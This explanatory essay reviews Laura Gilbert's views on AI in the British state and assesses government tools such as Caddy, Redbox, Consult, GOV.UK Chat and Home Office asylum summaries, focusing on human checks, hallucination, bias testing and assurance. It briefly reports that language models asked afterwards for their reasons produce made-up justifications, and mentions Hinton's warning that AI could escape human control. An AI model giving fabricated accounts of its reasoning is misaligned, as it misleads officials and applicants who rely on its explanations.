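# Laura Gilbert on the safe and responsible use of AI in the British state

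## Who Laura Gilbert is and why she thinks government must use AI

Laura Gilbert is a British data scientist who founded two technical teams at the centre of the UK government. The first, 10DS, supplies data and modelling to the Prime Minister's office at 10 Downing Street, and she directed it from September 2020. The second, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), builds AI software for public services. She set it up in late 2023 and left both teams in January 2025. She is now Senior Director of AI at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), through which the former prime minister advises governments. She wants the state to adopt AI much faster than it has, with people still making the decisions.

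### From particle physics to Downing Street

Gilbert describes her career as "a series of accidents" in *From Particle Physics to Parliament*, an August 2025 interview on the Digitally Curious podcast. After studying at Cambridge she spent a year in defence intelligence, where she did her first real coding, and then took a doctorate in particle physics at Oxford. Particle physicists claim a discovery only at five standard deviations, a signal that chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. After colleagues without tenure lost their jobs to a government funding cut, she moved into quantitative finance, where the evidence was never that strong. One trading firm had her team "breed" trading rules by testing a batch on past data, discarding the losers and swapping pieces of the winners' code to make the next generation, but the method did not work. Two of her three employers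 in finance collapsed and the third declined badly. She also saw people win a large bet and credit their own genius, even though some bets win by chance.

She spent most of the next ten years as chief technology officer of Rescon, a medical technology company, building simple apps for homeless people and for people whose disabilities left them unable to communicate. After the company was sold in March 2020, she became Downing Street's first director of data science that September. She told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that when she started, Downing Street's data consisted of a mass of spreadsheets and the occasional photograph of a table. By the time she left, her team had about 8,000 live data feeds.

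Persuading people to use the data was harder. Pignataro (2026), reporting on one of her talks in *Predicting the Future?*, writes that policy experts dismissed her models. She looked for the reason in the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In her retelling, Tetlock asked some 284 political experts whether various trends would rise, fall or stay the same, then waited twenty years to see whether they were right. They did slightly better than guesswork and worse than a straight line through the past figures, but they remained confident throughout. She has quoted the study ever since, and she refuses on principle to forecast where AI is going.

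After government she became head of AI for government at the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research institute in Oxford. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* gives the division of her week in that post: one day on secondment to TBI and another advising the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The balance soon shifted. Democracy for Sale's *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*, an article critical of TBI's technology funding, has her joining TBI after four months at the Ellison Institute. UKRI's *Dr Laura Gilbert*, a profile updated in April 2026, lists only the TBI directorship, where she leads its AI Innovation Lab, and a visiting professorship at the London School of Economics. (One recruitment firm's interview page calls her "Executive Director", but UKRI and the LSE both have "Senior Director".)

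### What i.AI was

Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, set up i.AI as a small group of engineers who would write software inside government instead of buying it. ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team* reported that the first advertisements covered 30 posts with salaries from £64,700 to £149,990, high for the civil service. In February 2024 Dowden announced in *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good* that the team would grow to 70. He had also agreed with the Treasury that departments would get money for AI projects only if they worked with i.AI, which in theory gave a very small unit a good deal of leverage.

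The team sat in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, and reported to Downing Street. After the July 2024 election it moved to DSIT. In January 2025, the month Gilbert left, it merged with other digital units into a new Government Digital Service, still within DSIT. The election also brought a hiring freeze that disrupted the team's planned growth to 70 and, Gilbert told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, took about eight months to lift. According to an archived copy of the Incubator for AI's *About us* page from July 2026, the team had about 60 staff, most of them from outside the civil service.

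In his speech, Dowden counted ten pilots within a few months. One looked for fraud and error in pharmacies, and another aimed to move asylum seekers out of hotels sooner. Two of the tools, Caddy and Redbox, come up constantly in Gilbert's interviews. Caddy, first used at the charity Citizens Advice, drafts answers for human advisers. The idea for Redbox came from a civil servant at a hackathon, a short event where mixed teams build prototypes. It let civil servants summarise and draft documents by chatting with an AI system, until the government closed it in December 2025.

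A third early tool reads the public's replies to government consultations. Government runs 700 or 800 of these a year, by Gilbert's count, and a team of perhaps 25 analysts could spend three to six months on one. The tool wrote the report in an hour, with references back to each comment. Dowden estimated that it could save up to £80 million a year. Gilbert is proud of the tool, but she told Digitally Curious that it is "a great example of answering the wrong problem with AI", because lobby groups and people with time on their hands dominate consultations. Summarising the replies faster does not make them more representative. Gilbert founded the team that built the tool, so her criticism is useful evidence against the idea that she wants AI everywhere.

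### Four terms

Caddy and Redbox both use a large language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction, usually with a little randomness in the choice, so the same question can produce different answers. Gilbert tried this with a senior politician, asking a chatbot about North Sea oil three times in the same words. She got a general summary, then an account of the commercial interests, then a history. Someone who had asked only once might have mistaken any of the three for a full account.

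The same mechanism explains hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as if it were true. Training favours likely continuations, which are often true, but predicting a continuation does not involve checking the claim. When the training text contains little about a subject, or the question contains a mistaken assumption, the most plausible sentence may well be wrong, and it will read as smoothly as the correct ones around it. Developers reduce the error rate by giving the model trusted documents to draw on and by training it further, but they have not eliminated errors.

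Government has two broad ways of managing this. A "human in the loop" is a person who checks an AI output, or makes the decision, before anything takes effect. Dowden promised this in 2024 when he distinguished AI suggestions from human decisions. "Assurance" means testing a system and documenting the results so that others can judge whether it is safe, fair and reliable. A person in the loop may catch individual mistakes, while a department should learn beforehand from assurance how often such mistakes will happen and whom they will affect.

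### The risk of not using AI

Gilbert's team was experimenting with early language models before most people in Whitehall had heard of them, for instance on public reports of incidents in maternity care. She recalls that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six people promptly declared themselves the government's new head of AI.

Around then she met Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI and who has since warned that it could escape human control. Hinton "terrified me", she says. She began work to get colleagues worried about safety. She says this came just before the government took larger steps, setting up a taskforce with an initial £100 million, holding the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and creating the AI Safety Institute. She does not claim to have caused these steps, and her account does not show how much her lobbying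 contributed.

Her second conclusion led to i.AI. She came to think that officials were busy with the dangers of other people using AI, and that "we were not worrying about the risks of us not doing it." She has not dropped the first worry, but she claims that a government that only guards against AI overlooks half the risk it faces.

Gilbert's first argument is that the country cannot go on paying for the National Health Service and other public services, "not the way we do now". She says AI could help pay for earlier and cheaper preventive care, move patients through the system faster and cut administration, and that without it "we are just going to decay". She was blunter in *How to cut through the AI hype and build real solutions*, an interview with Rutkowska for the public-sector network Apolitical. She said that taxes do not cover everything government has to do, and that if good use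 of AI means fewer civil servants, that is to some extent better for the country.

Delay also harms people directly. Her best example is from the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, where a handwritten letter could go unread for 50 weeks. People who write by hand are often cut off from digital services, and some are in serious trouble. She says some had died by the time an official replied. The department now uses an AI system to read the letters immediately and identify writers who seem vulnerable, so that staff can phone them. A safety review limited to the new system's errors would leave out the deaths of people waiting for replies under the old one.

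Her other main reason is expertise. She told Digitally Curious that a bank that fears hackers hires the best hackers it can find, and that government should do the same with AI. By her account, DSIT had about 2,200 staff before the 2024 reorganisation, of whom only 100 claimed some technical skill. When she began recruiting engineers, advisers told her to hire at least two "Whitehall sherpas" for each one, generalists who would interpret for the technologists. Instead, she used a practical coding test to hire engineers who could explain themselves. She thinks people who have never built software cannot judge whether a price is fair or a product is good, and that most unfair AI comes from unskilled builders. Her case for hiring experts is therefore about safety as much as speed, and I.AI's engineers were meant to serve both aims.

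### Whether the civil service avoids risk

"The civil service doesn't take risks," Gilbert said in *Government tech plans at risk from lack of civil service talent*, a summer 2025 interview with Computing. Someone who refused all risk would be the wrong hire for a business. In government, nobody loses customers to a competitor and individuals are rarely held responsible for failure, so officials can repeatedly waste hundreds of millions of pounds.

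She gave MPs an example from i.AI's work. The Prime Minister, the secretary of state and the responsible director general all wanted a system that had passed its pilot evaluation. The department's digital and data team did not want it, "and they won." She did not give the team's reasons. They may simply have been obstructive, but people who would have to maintain and secure a system for years can have good reasons to oppose it that a pilot does not reveal.

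The complaint about risk is also hard to reconcile with her later writing. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) describes a government that takes enormous risks. She has watched "four blokes from the same school" make policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza. Her main example is the Ministry of Justice's £3.7 billion reform of probation in 2014, which ministers pushed through quickly, without a pilot and against the objections of probation staff. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. The two accounts are consistent only if officials are avoiding blame, meaning any result that someone could measure and trace back to them. Gilbert nearly says this in the article, and it is a better explanation than aversion to risk. It also suggests a different remedy, because officials who fear blame need small trials that show failure early, while general encouragement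 to be bold could as easily produce another probation reform.

### What a cost of delay can justify

The argument from inaction is right that waiting is also a decision and can harm people, which cautious institutions tend to get wrong. How strongly it supports using AI beyond that depends on what the AI replaces. The system for benefits letters replaces almost nothing, so it could overlook a fair number of desperate writers and still improve on a 50-week queue, provided that staff read the remaining letters no later than before. Elsewhere a tool can create a new harm. Speaking to Computing, Gilbert praised Albania for an AI assistant that helps people fill in government forms, and for not worrying that it might get "the odd form wrong". If such a mistake denies a family its benefits, the family is worse off than it would have been with a slow but accurate clerk. To judge the assistant, one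 would need to know how many forms it gets wrong, how serious the mistakes are, and how easily families can get them corrected.

Her financial case is less certain than it sounds. When MPs asked about the government's figure of £45 billion in savings from digitisation, she called the method sound and the result "a reasonable guess, but of course it is a guess". She would rather see a list of 15 to 25 projects with an evaluation of each. Richard Pope, the first product manager of the GOV.UK website, gave evidence beside her and thought ministers had let AI become synonymous with savings. He pointed to new planning software for local councils that saved officers a great deal of time through good design and, as far as he knew, contained no AI. He added that projects that begin from a savings target tend to serve the public badly. Pressure on the health budget is therefore a reason to change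 how services work, and AI has to be weighed against other ways of doing that.

"We are just going to decay" is also in some tension with Tetlock, because it is a long-range forecast by an expert in her own field, the kind she tells audiences to distrust. She could reply that she advises people to think in terms of possible outcomes and keep checking which one is happening. But that advice supports trying a tool and measuring the results rather than assuming in advance that it will be worthwhile.

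An early i.AI project aimed to reduce harmful interactions between medicines, which by the estimate Gilbert cites kill up to 22,000 people a year in the UK and cost about £1 billion. Her team first offered family doctors a tool to warn of these interactions, but the doctors were already swamped with pop-up alerts and said "Please go away." The team then turned to pharmacists, who already carry out medication reviews and could use AI to find the patients at highest risk. That version was still being tested when Gilbert spoke to Rutkowska in 2025. The deaths were an equally strong reason to build either version quickly, so the team could not have used them to choose between the two.

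## Errors in AI output and the place of human judgement

"We don't think AI should make decisions for people," Gilbert told Rutkowska. She thinks it can get "the right decision to the right person" much faster by clearing paperwork and giving officials better information, which leaves them more time for anyone who needs to talk to a human being. She calls this making government "more human". She qualified the rule by saying that replacing human decisions is inappropriate "most of the time", because neither society nor the technology is at that stage. So she allows for some exceptions now and may allow for more as the technology improves.

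A person in one of these systems may be there to talk to clients or to catch the software's mistakes. Gilbert mostly discusses talking to clients. Catching mistakes matters more for safety, and how well it works depends on who checks the output, when they check it, and what information they have.

### Answers that mislead without being false

In her interviews, Gilbert talks less about hallucination than about users who believe whatever they read. She told Digitally Curious that she objected to the three different answers on North Sea oil because the chatbot "guides you in a way that's uncontrolled". The problem was what each answer left out. Every sentence in all three could have been true, so checking the facts would not have helped the politician.

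At TBI her team is therefore building tools for political leaders that ask questions before writing anything. Someone who wants a speech must first describe the audience, the tone and the points to include. This should help with vague requests, a common source of bad answers, but it doesn't address invented facts and it depends on users knowing what they want.

Gilbert also corrected her interviewer, Andrew Grill, who tells audiences to ask a chatbot to justify its answer so that they can see its working. She replied that when the request comes after the answer, the model is "faking the reasoning really". It writes a plausible justification for text it has already produced, and nothing ensures that this matches the process that led to the answer. She thinks such explanations can still be useful in brainstorming, where it hardly matters whether the reasoning is real, but people who take them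 at face value "can be heavily misled". This is a particular concern for government, because an official who refuses an application owes the applicant the actual reasons, and a justification generated afterwards by a model cannot supply them.

Gilbert complains that officials filter nearly everything a minister sees, and she wants senior people to use AI to challenge their own staff. That could be healthy, but the AI answers about North Sea oil were also filtered, differently each time and for no reason anyone could inspect. A minister is probably safest reading both the official briefing and the AI output and checking each against the other.

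### How Caddy works

Caddy is the i.AI tool that best fits her position. Many advisers at Citizens Advice are trainees or volunteers. When they couldn't solve a client's problem, they used to message a supervisor, who worked out an answer and wrote back. As demand grew, the supervisors could not keep up.

Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how advisers use Caddy. The adviser types a question into the office's ordinary chat software. Caddy searches two trusted sources, GOV.UK and the charity's reference site, and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and approves or rejects it. According to i.AI's user guide, *Introducing Caddy*, advisers see only approved answers or, if a draft is rejected, the supervisor's comments. The adviser then explains the answer to the client, who never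 uses the software.

This is about as good as a check can be, because the checker knows the subject and has the source to hand, and nobody can act on the draft until the check is done. Gilbert says people are kept in the process because clients have come specifically to speak to a person. Her colleague Andreas Varotsis, i.AI's head of AI capability, gave the other reason in UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*: "we're trying to mitigate AI hallucination and risk."

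### What the Caddy trial can show

Gilbert told Rutkowska that advisers using Caddy are 2.5 times more confident in their advice and that members of the public report a 60% higher resolution rate. She gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a similar figure of about 60% for resolved cases. i.AI published lower figures. Its project page, *Caddy*, reports from a randomised controlled trial that advisers with the tool were twice as likely to report confidence and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. In UKAuthority's account of the same results, which came from more than 1,000 calls, advisers rather than members of the public said the issue had been resolved. Gilbert may have had other data, but the published figures are safer to use.

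Random assignment is a strength, because it rules out the possibility that the keenest advisers chose to use Caddy. The outcome measures are weaker. Confidence is good only if the advice is right, and a trainee would feel just as confident passing on a mistake that a supervisor had missed. An adviser who thinks a case is resolved at the end of a call does not yet know whether the benefit was paid.

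Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts without revision, usually within about four minutes of the question. Stanford Justice Innovation treats the 80% as an accuracy rate, but a hurried supervisor can approve a wrong draft or reject a correct one over its wording. To measure accuracy, i.AI would need experts to mark a sample of answers without knowing which came from Caddy. That would also show how often unaided supervisors make mistakes, and it is hard to judge the 80% without that comparison.

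Drafts failed when the two websites did not cover a specialist question about welfare or debt, or when the question was vague. The Citizens Advice team planned to have Caddy ask follow-up questions, the remedy Gilbert favours at TBI.

Since then the checks have become less strict. Supervisors were still a bottleneck, and some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. By March 2025 the team was considering that, along with a bank of "100% accurate" answers that no supervisor would review and perhaps a chatbot for clients. In September 2026, long after Gilbert had left, i.AI's *Building better frontline services* described a tool in use at more than 40 offices that sends responses for human checks "when needed". This may be a sensible use of supervisors' time, but the trial tested a version in which a supervisor saw every answer, so its results can't be used to judge this one.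 Somebody now has to decide which answers need checking, and can easily mistake a fluent but wrong answer for a routine one.

### Leaving the check to the user

i.AI left users of Redbox, the chat tool for civil servants, to check its answers themselves. DSIT's April 2025 public record of the tool, *Redbox*, describes a footer on each response warning that language models may make mistakes and that users should always verify the output. By then, about 2,000 civil servants were using Redbox and roughly 150 more were joining each week, while the training programme was still in development. The record's list of known risks includes untrained users doing something "risky, incorrect" or damaging.

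Gilbert wants civil servants to learn by doing much the same thing. She told MPs that training should mean giving people the AI and showing them how to generate a policy paper, "and then you make sure that it is right". Checking is the difficult step. She says Redbox began as a way to help ministers' private offices with complex, 200-page regulatory documents. An official who has read such a document can check a summary in minutes, but one who used Redbox for lack of time to read it would have to read it anyway to find what the summary left out.

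Redbox also did little to steer its users. According to the record, the team intentionally built "the thinnest possible wrapper" around the underlying models, because detailed built-in instructions produced confusing responses in unusual cases. Gilbert's tools at TBI take the opposite approach. Both choices are defensible, since it is hard to build the right questions into a general-purpose tool, but a thin wrapper depends much more on the user's skill.

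Checking can work, and still save time, when the task is narrow. i.AI's *Insights* page summarises a 2026 evaluation of Extract, which turns councils' planning documents into digital records. The team concluded that Extract was "not suitable to be an automated solution" because users had to correct its drafts, yet estimated that it could halve the time the work takes. The evidence on the consultation tool is less clear. When 125 reviewers checked the themes it had assigned to replies on benefits reform, they left them unchanged for 73% of responses and spent 19 seconds on each. They clearly did not approve everything, but someone who sees a suggested theme first may accept one that they would not have chosen themselves.

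Checking AI output about medicines may require knowledge of the individual patient as well as of medicine. Because of limitations in the data, i.AI abandoned the pharmacists' tool that Gilbert had described as in testing and ran a study on real NHS records instead. Across 277 expert-reviewed cases, the AI detected every known prescribing problem but raised false alarms in 17% of patients. It identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. *Building better frontline services* attributes the failures mainly to poor reasoning about the patient's context rather than to gaps in medical knowledge. A pharmacist who checked the system's statements against a textbook would therefore miss many of its errors.

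### The letters that nobody flags

The person has a different role in Gilbert's favourite example of humane AI, a system that picks out letters to the Department for Work and Pensions for an urgent phone call. She says it chooses the letters by sentiment analysis, which estimates a writer's emotional state from the wording.

If the system flags someone who is fine, the caller discovers the mistake in one phone call. But if it misses someone in danger, the letter stays in the queue and no one has any reason to look at it. The human check therefore catches only the harmless errors. The system could easily miss people who write stiffly or in poor English, or who report a death in the family in one flat sentence and then ask about a payment. Gilbert gives no error rate in either interview, and she does not say how soon anyone reads the letters that the system does not flag.

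This also poses a difficulty for her rule, because the software decides whom to phone today, which is arguably the most important decision in the whole process. She could fairly answer that the order of calls used to depend on date of arrival, and that this worked badly. That is a good defence of the system, but it also defends letting AI decide something. The obvious safeguard is for staff to read a random sample of unflagged letters every week and count how many of the writers should have had a call.

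### Asylum interviews

The Home Office has tested the hardest case, in which a person makes the decision but an AI summary shapes what that person sees first. In two eight-week trials in 2024, it gave a test group of caseworkers AI summaries of asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that this group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%.

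Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation reported no effect, good or bad, on the quality of decisions, but this finding covers only the summaries that passed the specialists' review. Running such a review on every case would be expensive, and without it caseworkers would be the only check.

The summaries did not cite the transcript passages they drew on, a deliberate choice to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, which may look odd to someone who remembers the interview. In a survey answered by only 26 users, 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries that passed. The second tool in the trials, which searched the Home Office's notes on conditions in other countries, had a better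 arrangement because it gave references and caseworkers still had to open the full note.

None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because people who rely too much on a summary are unlikely to know it. The Home Office admits that its sample was too small to test fully for different effects on different groups, and it recommends continuous monitoring during any wider use.

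Campaigners judge the same figures much more harshly. Campbell, in *The Home Office's new "ChatGPT-style" LLM tool is riddled with mistakes*, objects to calling 9% a "small proportion" when a wrong decision can lead to someone's death, and worries about what overwhelmed caseworkers will do with biased or faulty text. He notes that 90,686 cases were awaiting a first decision at the end of 2024. At the pilot's rate, summarising all of them would produce about 8,000 defective summaries. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, adds that the spread of the errors across nationalities and languages is unknown. If the errors cluster in one language, the rate for people who speak it is much higher than the average.

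Although critics have not shown that a faulty summary changed any decision, the burden of proof should fall on the Home Office, which wants to use the tool and has not shown that caseworkers would catch such a summary. After the pilot, a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* said the summary tool was not yet in operational use. *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, an event notice from SOAS, a London university, says that both tools are now entering the process and that applicants do not learn when officials use them. That removes another possible check, because the applicant is the person most likely to notice an omission. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent investigation, remedies for the people affected and comprehensive guidance for caseworkers before any further use.

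### Answering the public directly

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government business with no adviser between it and the user. In May 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) was opening it to all users of the GOV.UK app. When MPs asked Gilbert about the project a year earlier, she said "Why not?" and called it a normal thing for an organisation to do.

The developers have replaced the supervisor with a series of automatic controls, described in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The software first classifies each question and blocks inappropriate ones. It then searches published guidance for relevant passages, gives them to a language model and tells it to answer from those alone. A further filter checks the draft before the software shows it to the user with links to the source pages. People still test the system, study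 its logs and review problems that the monitoring flags, but they do not read each answer before it goes out.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that the accuracy of the tool's answers rose from 76% in the first benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the failures were answers that covered only part of the question, so the 10% failure rate is less alarming than it sounds. However, an answer about an appeal that leaves out the deadline can do as much damage as a false one, and GDS does not say how many of the failures were serious.

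GDS also says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than the widely used consumer assistants, which is an advantage if people would otherwise ask one of those. The team found that some questions were too ambiguous to answer, and it taught the system to ask for clarification, much as Gilbert recommends. In the pilots, the system still had no way to pass someone to a human adviser with access to their records, which some users wanted. This is a serious gap by the standard Gilbert gave MPs, that AI tools should get people who need to talk to someone "to the right person faster".

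GOV.UK Chat carries a warning that it can make mistakes, and GDS says users expect one. A month after the May announcement, Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) suggested that a disclaimer which might be enough for a private company is not enough for the state, because wrong advice harms the people who follow it and further reduces trust in public services. The panel has a point, and it applies even more strongly to GOV.UK Chat than to Redbox. A colleague usually sees a civil servant's bad draft before it affects anyone, but if GOV.UK Chat wrongly leads someone to believe that they cannot claim a benefit, they may never apply, and then no official will see the mistake.

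### Albania and "the odd form wrong"

In her interview with Computing, Gilbert praised Albania's relaxed attitude to mistakes by its form-filling assistant. Her praise seems to contradict the care that went into Caddy.

The two positions fit her rule about decisions. An assistant that helps to fill in a form makes no decisions, and both the applicant and the official who processes the form have a chance to correct it. She can consistently accept more errors where they are easy to correct and the alternative is no help. But she did not attach that condition when she praised Albania, and without it the remark is too generous. It is also hard to reconcile with her warning about people who accept AI output without question. Someone who needs help with a form because they cannot follow the questions is unlikely to notice that the assistant has ticked the wrong box.

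## Testing and risk before a tool is released

Gilbert blames most unfair AI on bad workmanship. When a government system treats one group worse than another, she told Rutkowska, it is "an accidental professional failing", because nobody sets out to build such a thing. Her examples include an automatic checker that rejects passport photos of black women twice as often as everyone else's, and American parole software that she says kept black prisoners in and let white ones out. She overstates the parole result, but her explanation is serious. She says the builders misunderstood the statistics and missed the bias in their data. Such software is typically trained on records of new arrests after release. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, those records exaggerate their risk, and the software will reproduce the exaggeration even if the code works correctly.

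Gilbert allowed that marketing and social media giants may do harm on purpose, but she left out this one exception when she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that people "never do that on purpose".

Gilbert thinks a department should hire qualified people who understand the data and care about the results. They should test each tool for bias and let outsiders try to make it go wrong, a practice known as red-teaming. They should then fix any problems they find and test again, using statistical measures to confirm that the bias has gone. She thinks anyone who skips these steps has not done the basic job.

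Hiring therefore matters a lot to her. Applicants for engineering posts at i.AI got some data, access to a software service, and four hours to build an app that solved a set problem. Interviewers then read the code and asked which model the applicant had chosen and why. She doesn't trust the civil service's usual interviews about past behaviour, because anyone can fill a CV with the right programming languages. She asks instead whether Google would hire the person. As she describes it, the test rewards applicants for building quickly and explaining clearly, but doesn't check whether they look for bias. i.AI could easily have checked this by giving them skewed data and seeing who noticed.

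### Rules and guidelines

Gilbert told Digitally Curious that past failures came from builders who never checked whether a system responded the same way to white and black people, so people are mistaken to look to regulation and ethical guidelines for the answer. When the MP Allison Gardner asked her what governance would ensure that new systems were maintained and eventually decommissioned, she said that good methods already existed and that doing this depended on "the professionalism of the people implementing it".

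Gilbert's distrust of documents goes back to her early days in government, when someone gave her a 200-page data strategy to approve and a day to read it. She didn't want to sign because she thought it would not solve the problem within five years, and she says it hasn't. She prefers standards that engineers build into software, like the health service's format for exchanging patient data, where a record that doesn't fit the format will not go through. She told MPs that AI ethics is technical in the same way: "it's how you build it". Richard Pope agreed about data standards, saying that publishing them on a website achieves little and that government gets them adopted by building shared systems that depend on them.

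The comparison with a data format is imperfect. Software can check whether a record fits a format, but a person has to decide how large a gap between black and white applicants is too large.

In an interview with the recruitment firm Harvey Nash, Gilbert said policy can keep pace with AI if it targets the outcomes that government wants or fears. A rule about one technology soon becomes obsolete because new technologies are hard to predict, and hardly anyone foresaw ChatGPT. For example, a limit on how much rejection rates for passport photos may differ between groups would still apply if the face-recognition software changed. But such a limit works only if someone measures the rejection rates, preferably someone who did not build the software.

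### The five assurance principles

i.AI published its own principles on 14 August 2024, while Gilbert led it, in a blog post that its *Insights* page still lists. They closely follow the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation. Gilbert, in *AI for Public good*, a slide presentation, gives a line of explanation for each.

"Safe, secure and robust" means the team checks that a product behaves properly and that nobody can exploit it or make it leak data. UKAuthority's *i.AI sets out five assurance principles for AI* (2024) adds that the team must consider how much human oversight a system has and what would limit the harm if it failed.

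"Appropriately transparent and explainable" covers publishing code where possible and being able to explain a decision to a non-specialist. The promise in the slides covers "any outputs", which is hard to keep with a language model because, according to Gilbert, a model asked afterwards for its reasons will make them up. Linking an answer to its source, as Caddy does, is a more realistic promise.

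"Fair" means taking precautions so that the tools introduce no "additional bias". The word "additional" makes this a weak standard, because parole software that exactly reproduced the prejudices of a human parole board would meet it.

i.AI's phrase "improvable and open to challenge" means that people can report problems and the team will fix them. UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes AI assurance toolkit and techniques* lists the white paper's version as "contestability and redress". i.AI's wording omits redress. Fixing a photo checker helps later applicants, but it doesn't get a passport for the woman whose photo was wrongly rejected.

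Under the principle "accountable with clear governance", i.AI uses internal processes to hold its team to the other principles "to the best of our ability". The slide does not name anyone outside the team who could judge whether it had met them.

Farzana Chowdhury, then i.AI's public engagement and strategy manager, added that checks must be proportionate. The team was trying out many ideas quickly, and she expected many to fail before they met a real user, so fully assuring every one would have wasted effort. This fits the stages Gilbert described to Rutkowska. The team starts with scoping, working out what the problem is, what a solution would be worth, who would use it and whether they want it. Engineers, designers and user researchers then build a prototype, test it internally (alpha), test it with users (beta) and finally release it in full. It is reasonable for the checks to get heavier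 along the way, but a tool's stage is an imperfect guide to its risk, because a prototype loaded with real patient records could leak them before it had any users.

### Redbox and the prescriptions tool

i.AI gave the first version of Redbox to a few ministers' private offices, which liked the idea but not the tool. Gilbert says her team had to admit that it hadn't understood what they needed, and rebuilding took about six months. By 2025 she was reporting a net promoter score of about 57, close to Apple's 61 and well above Microsoft's 38. The score is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who are unhappy with it. It measures popularity, so it might not have fallen even if a summary left out the crucial paragraph of a document.

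More than 6,000 civil servants had used Redbox by October 2025, when i.AI explained why it was closing the tool, and the team retired the code that December. DSIT says in its public record that i.AI built Redbox because departments had no access to Copilot or ChatGPT. Although Redbox was popular, it closed once that purpose had gone. In 2026 the digital government minister, Ian Murray, told MPs that "more modern, widely available platforms" had overtaken several of the AI pilots his department had closed, including Redbox, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). Redbox was still a worthwhile stopgap because it gave officials a secure tool when they had no other.

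*From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the Department for Business and Trade kept its own copy of Redbox and developed it differently. Staff now choose from tools for particular jobs, such as checking the argument and evidence in a paper before it goes to a minister, and the system can cite the relevant page of a source. Dennen and Chernbumroong concluded that the most general AI applications are not the most valuable ones in government. i.AI might have reached the same view before it released the first Redbox if it had scoped the project more carefully.

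i.AI designed the prescriptions tool to fill a gap in existing software. Gilbert says that software stops a doctor from prescribing two directly conflicting drugs together, but doesn't flag dangerous interactions when a doctor adds a drug for a patient who may already take as many as 19. Family doctors didn't want another alert, so i.AI went to pharmacists instead. Gilbert concluded, "You have to find the right users for your product." Asking the doctors early was good practice and probably kept i.AI from finishing a version that doctors didn't want.

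The tool found willing users, but i.AI later abandoned it. Murray's letter lists it, under the name Medguard, among pilots that "successfully showed how AI can improve workplace efficiency", which seems generous. The letter also lists Caddy as closed, although i.AI still described it as in use at Citizens Advice offices that September. Presumably the offices kept using Caddy after the central team stopped working on it.

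### The consultation tool against human reviewers

i.AI's most thorough published test is of Consult, its tool for analysing replies to public consultations. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tried it on a live Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. They reported in March, two months after Gilbert left, on a tool that her team had built.

Consult first generates a list of themes for each question from all the replies, and officials can edit the list. A language model then assigns themes to every reply, and officials check the result. In the Scottish trial, six expert reviewers divided the replies between them. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of replies and took a median of 23 seconds per reply.

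The average F1 score, a common measure of agreement, was 0.76 out of 1. The score for one reply is twice the number of themes Consult got right, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the number it wrongly added and the number it missed. If Consult finds themes A and B where the reviewer finds A, B and C, the score is 4 divided by 5, or 0.8.

Human reviewers also disagree with one another. In an earlier, unpublished i.AI evaluation, two of them chose exactly the same themes only 62% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.81. Makinson and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that Consult comes close to human performance. The comparison probably overstates its performance, though, because the Scottish reviewers, like those who checked the benefits replies, saw Consult's answers first. A fairer test would have them sort the same replies without seeing those answers.

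Makinson and colleagues describe the rankings of themes as "near-identical" before and after review. On the question they use as an illustration, the top two themes changed places. Reviewers reduced the number of replies Consult had assigned to one theme from 318 to 250, and raised the number for the other from 277 to 329. Makinson and colleagues consider such a move minor because both themes stay near the top, but it would have changed the answer for a minister who wanted to know what worried people most.

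Consult was worst at identifying themes that were not on its list. Reviewers marked nearly 800 replies as containing some "other" theme, and Consult marked 47. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added that label, they also removed Consult's "no reason given" label. Apparently, some people had made an argument that the list did not cover, and the software had recorded them as making none. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes, and most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult shortened too far, so the problem may be easy to fix. It is worth fixing because arguments that officials have not thought of are among the best things a consultation can produce.

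The reviewers hoped to check only a sample of replies once they had more confidence in the software. In a press release on the trial, the UK government promised that officials "will always review" how Consult sorts the replies. When DSIT used its software on 800 replies about digital inclusion, staff still had to read every one to write the full report, which qualifies Gilbert's account of producing a report in an hour.

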